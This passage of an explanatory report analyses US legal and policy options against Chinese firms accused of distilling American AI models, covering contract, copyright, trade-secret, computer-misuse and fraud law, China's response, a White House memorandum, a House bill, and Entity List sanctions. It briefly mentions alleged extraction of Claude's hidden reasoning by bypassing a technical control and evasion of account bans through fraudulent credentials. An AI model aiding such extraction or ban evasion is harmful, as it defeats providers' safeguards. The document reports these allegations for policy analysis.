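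The provider also has to prove its losses. Suppose Moonshot paid $1 million for Claude's answers and Anthropic later lost $50 million in sales to Kimi. To recover the $50 million, Anthropic would have to show that customers left because of the distilled data, not because Kimi was cheaper or Moonshot's own research was good.

Copyright law can also block claims based on a company's terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, partly because X was using its terms to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users. An AI company that doesn't own its model's answers could face the same objection, though other courts have been more willing to enforce such terms.

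Even a plaintiff that clearly won in a US court might collect little money. The United States and China have no treaty that obliges their courts to enforce each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse if a judgment conflicts with China's public interest, and the Chinese government has rejected these accusations. Collecting from Alibaba would be easier than from most of the other firms, because it does business in the United States and its shares trade in New York.

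### Copyright

American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. When Claude writes a bug fix, nobody at Anthropic chooses the words, so Anthropic probably has no copyright in them. If anyone contributed enough to have a claim, it would more likely be the customer who wrote the prompt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms also assign customers any rights the companies have in the answers.

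The software that runs a model has human authors, but a distiller never copies it. A student model that learns to solve problems the way Claude does has picked up methods and style, which copyright doesn't protect. If a court decided that Claude's answers were protected by copyright, a Chinese firm could still argue that training on them was fair use, the same exception that American AI companies rely on when authors sue them.

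### Trade secrets

Under federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's ordinary answers fit this definition badly because the provider sends them to anyone who pays. Just Security considers it a novel question whether systematically extracted answers could qualify.

*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives the American companies some support. A competitor used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that the collection as a whole could be a trade secret even if each quote was public, and that taking so much of it by bot might be improper. An AI company could similarly argue that the behaviour of its whole model is not public, even though any one answer is.

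Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because providers take steps to hide it. The owner must also show that the other side used improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (working out how a product works by studying it). If DeepSeek got around a technical control to recover Claude Opus's reasoning, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic would have a fairly good case. The case would be much weaker for prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, since Claude sent that text as an ordinary reply.

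### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits using a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a licence-plate database in return for a bribe, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, an AI company's customer with a valid account probably doesn't violate the Act just by training another model on the replies.

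A firm that returns after being banned is in a weaker legal position. In 2016, Facebook won a case against Power Ventures, which kept connecting to Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. If Alibaba knew about the ban, the two cases are quite similar. Just Security argues that computer-misuse charges may fit better than trade-secret charges, because the firms allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions.

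Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property through lies sent electronically. Paying with someone else's card is an easy case. A firm that gave a false name but paid the full price could argue that it cheated nobody, though this defence has been weaker since 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who lied to win painting work and then did it properly. Prosecutors would still have to show that a model's answers count as property and, if a reseller told the lies, that the AI firm knowingly took part in the scheme.

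Just Security points out that indictments of people in China are hard to enforce. But they can make travel risky. For example, Italian police arrested a Chinese man on holiday in Milan, and Italy then extradited him to the United States on hacking charges (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

### The American companies' own training data

The American companies trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the settlement came to about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, and that many people online found Anthropic's complaint about distillation ironic. According to Just Security, Elon Musk called Anthropic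 "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

The judge in the authors' case ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The accusations against the Chinese firms rest on a similar distinction between learning from text, which may be lawful, and getting it by improper means. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss that distinction when authors use it while relying on it against DeepSeek.

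Supporters of the accusations reply that the Chinese firms' conduct was worse because of its scale and deception. Scale is a poor reason, because the 500,000 works would contain about 50 billion tokens (at 100,000 tokens a book), and the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 contained an estimated 32 to 320 billion.

Deception is a better reason, because opening thousands of accounts under false names is clearly different from reading a public web page, although it is less clearly worse than downloading pirated books. Just Security adds that authors can sue an American company in American courts and that the US government has its own security interest in keeping these abilities from China's military. The first point is especially persuasive because the authors got paid, while Anthropic has no comparable way to collect from a firm in China. In any case, a firm accused of fraud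 can't normally defend itself by pointing out that the victim infringed someone else's copyright.

### The Chinese ministry's argument

China's Ministry of Commerce says the accusations have no legal basis. According to Xinhua, it calls distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" that the United States has politicised. The ministry seems to be arguing that the technique is lawful everywhere, so the US government has no grounds to punish Chinese firms for it. It made a similar argument in July, when US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that such threats "lack factual and legal grounds". In its English statement, the ministry accuses the United States of imposing sanctions on "fabricated grounds".

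This is a reasonable answer to the broad charge of "theft of U.S. intellectual property", since copyright and trade secrets are among the weaker legal claims. A breach of a company's terms is also arguably a private dispute that doesn't justify government sanctions. But the ministry doesn't address the false accounts or the alleged extraction of hidden reasoning, where the American claims are stronger.

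China's own law also weakens the argument. Since October 2025, its Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. It is uncertain whether this covers a model's replies to a foreign customer, but China clearly accepts that the way a company obtains data can be unlawful even if the later use of that data is common.

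### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios's April memorandum, NSTM-4, ordered no penalties. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that, under the memorandum, the administration would tell American AI companies about distillation attempts, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

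Uren thought these steps were reasonable but would not stop distillation, because similar measures had failed for 20 years to stop Chinese intellectual property theft. He was disappointed that the memorandum did not mention stronger chip controls.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the companies were sharing little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange. It recommends that the government say narrow sharing of security information is acceptable, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did for cybersecurity in 2014.

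### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on 15 April 2026 to identify and punish distillers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, a "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's abilities without permission to build or improve another model. The extractor must also have done at least one of three things:

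- got around access controls
- used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- broken terms that specifically ban using the model's output for training

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, the use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. They would not need the training data, which outsiders usually lack.

The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which foreign firms had carried out such attacks and which had sold access to fraudulent accounts. It would report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law and publish a list of attackers. The president could then freeze the attackers' American property, but would not have to.

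As introduced, the bill also requires officials to vote on whether to restrict exports to attackers, but only for attacks after the assessment. This gives Chinese firms a good reason to stop distilling by then, because they would avoid the vote, although they could still face sanctions for what they did earlier.

The bill's definition also covers anyone who breaks the terms, even without a false account, and any foreign attacker, not only those in China or Russia. A French start-up that openly used its own account to train a model on Claude's answers without permission could qualify. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports criticism that the terms are a poor basis for federal sanctions because companies can change them whenever they like. Critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to make the government publish a summary of its evidence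 against each firm.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the AI bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, but neither chamber has passed it (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The Huizenga amendment listed among the proposals for the House floor is instead about sharing missile technology with Britain and Australia (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version had cleared only a committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Congress may therefore still be able to add the AI bill.

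*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate October proposal that would have NIST help companies defend themselves.

### What listing and sanctions would do

The US government doesn't need a new law to penalise a Chinese firm. Just Security recommends first adding firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and imposing sanctions only if they don't stop.

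| Measure | Effect on a named firm | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send it American chips, software or other controlled technology, and officials would normally refuse | The firm may still rent computing abroad or use a new subsidiary |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | It loses access to some defence contracts and looks like a riskier business partner | Few AI firms in China depend on such contracts |
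| Treasury list of military-industrial companies | Americans face limits on investing in it | It can still raise money elsewhere |
| Blocking sanctions | Its American property is frozen, and Americans cannot do business with it without permission | They could disrupt American companies that use its models |

To add a firm to the Entity List, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. This is a lower standard than in a civil or criminal trial, and officials can rely on secret evidence. Listing a firm is much easier than prosecuting it, but the public is less able to check whether the government has listed the right firm.

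DW (2026) reports that listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services. Just Security describes the effect on cloud access as less certain, because Chinese firms have rented computing through intermediaries and foreign data centres. Z.AI's experience also suggests that listing has limited effect. The Commerce Department listed the firm in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2 still came within about six months of a comparable American model.

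Blocking sanctions would be much harsher. Chinese firms release many of their models openly, and American companies build products on them. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that sanctions would raise difficult questions about these American companies' licences, payments and hosting. A company that had already downloaded Kimi's weights might need guidance from the Treasury on whether it could keep using them.

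### What has happened since the advisory

As of early December 2026, the US government had announced no sanctions, Entity List additions, prosecutions or other penalties against any of the six firms for distillation. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when it accused three of the firms in February. None has become public since.

The US took two related measures in November. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips abroad. Five days later, the department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List along with six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to the risk that the companies would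 divert AI chips, not to distillation. The Pentagon had already added Alibaba itself to its list of military companies in June, three months before the advisory (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*).

The main obstacle to penalties seems to be diplomatic. In 2025, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said listing and sanctions were both options if covert distillation became intellectual property theft, DW reports. Moonshot, the main target at the time, told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to its design.

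China retaliated after the Pentagon expanded its list in June, restricting exports to 10 American organisations and taking measures against 46 American companies in government purchasing, according to MOFCOM (2026). Just Security argues that limits on critical minerals would hurt the United States more than action against its AI companies, which sell little in China. By early December, the Chinese government had threatened countermeasures over distillation but had not publicly taken any specifically for that reason.

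The two governments could also negotiate. In September the Chinese ministry noted that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI, and offered to discuss the issue in those talks. Just Security suggests easing pressure on firms that make verifiable commitments to stop distilling and to dismantle their account networks. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because a firm could stop sending requests and still train on answers it had saved or bought.

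The American companies' defences may be having more effect than the threat of punishment. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned, and quotes an unnamed source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The source expected the new computing rule to push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses access to its overseas computing.
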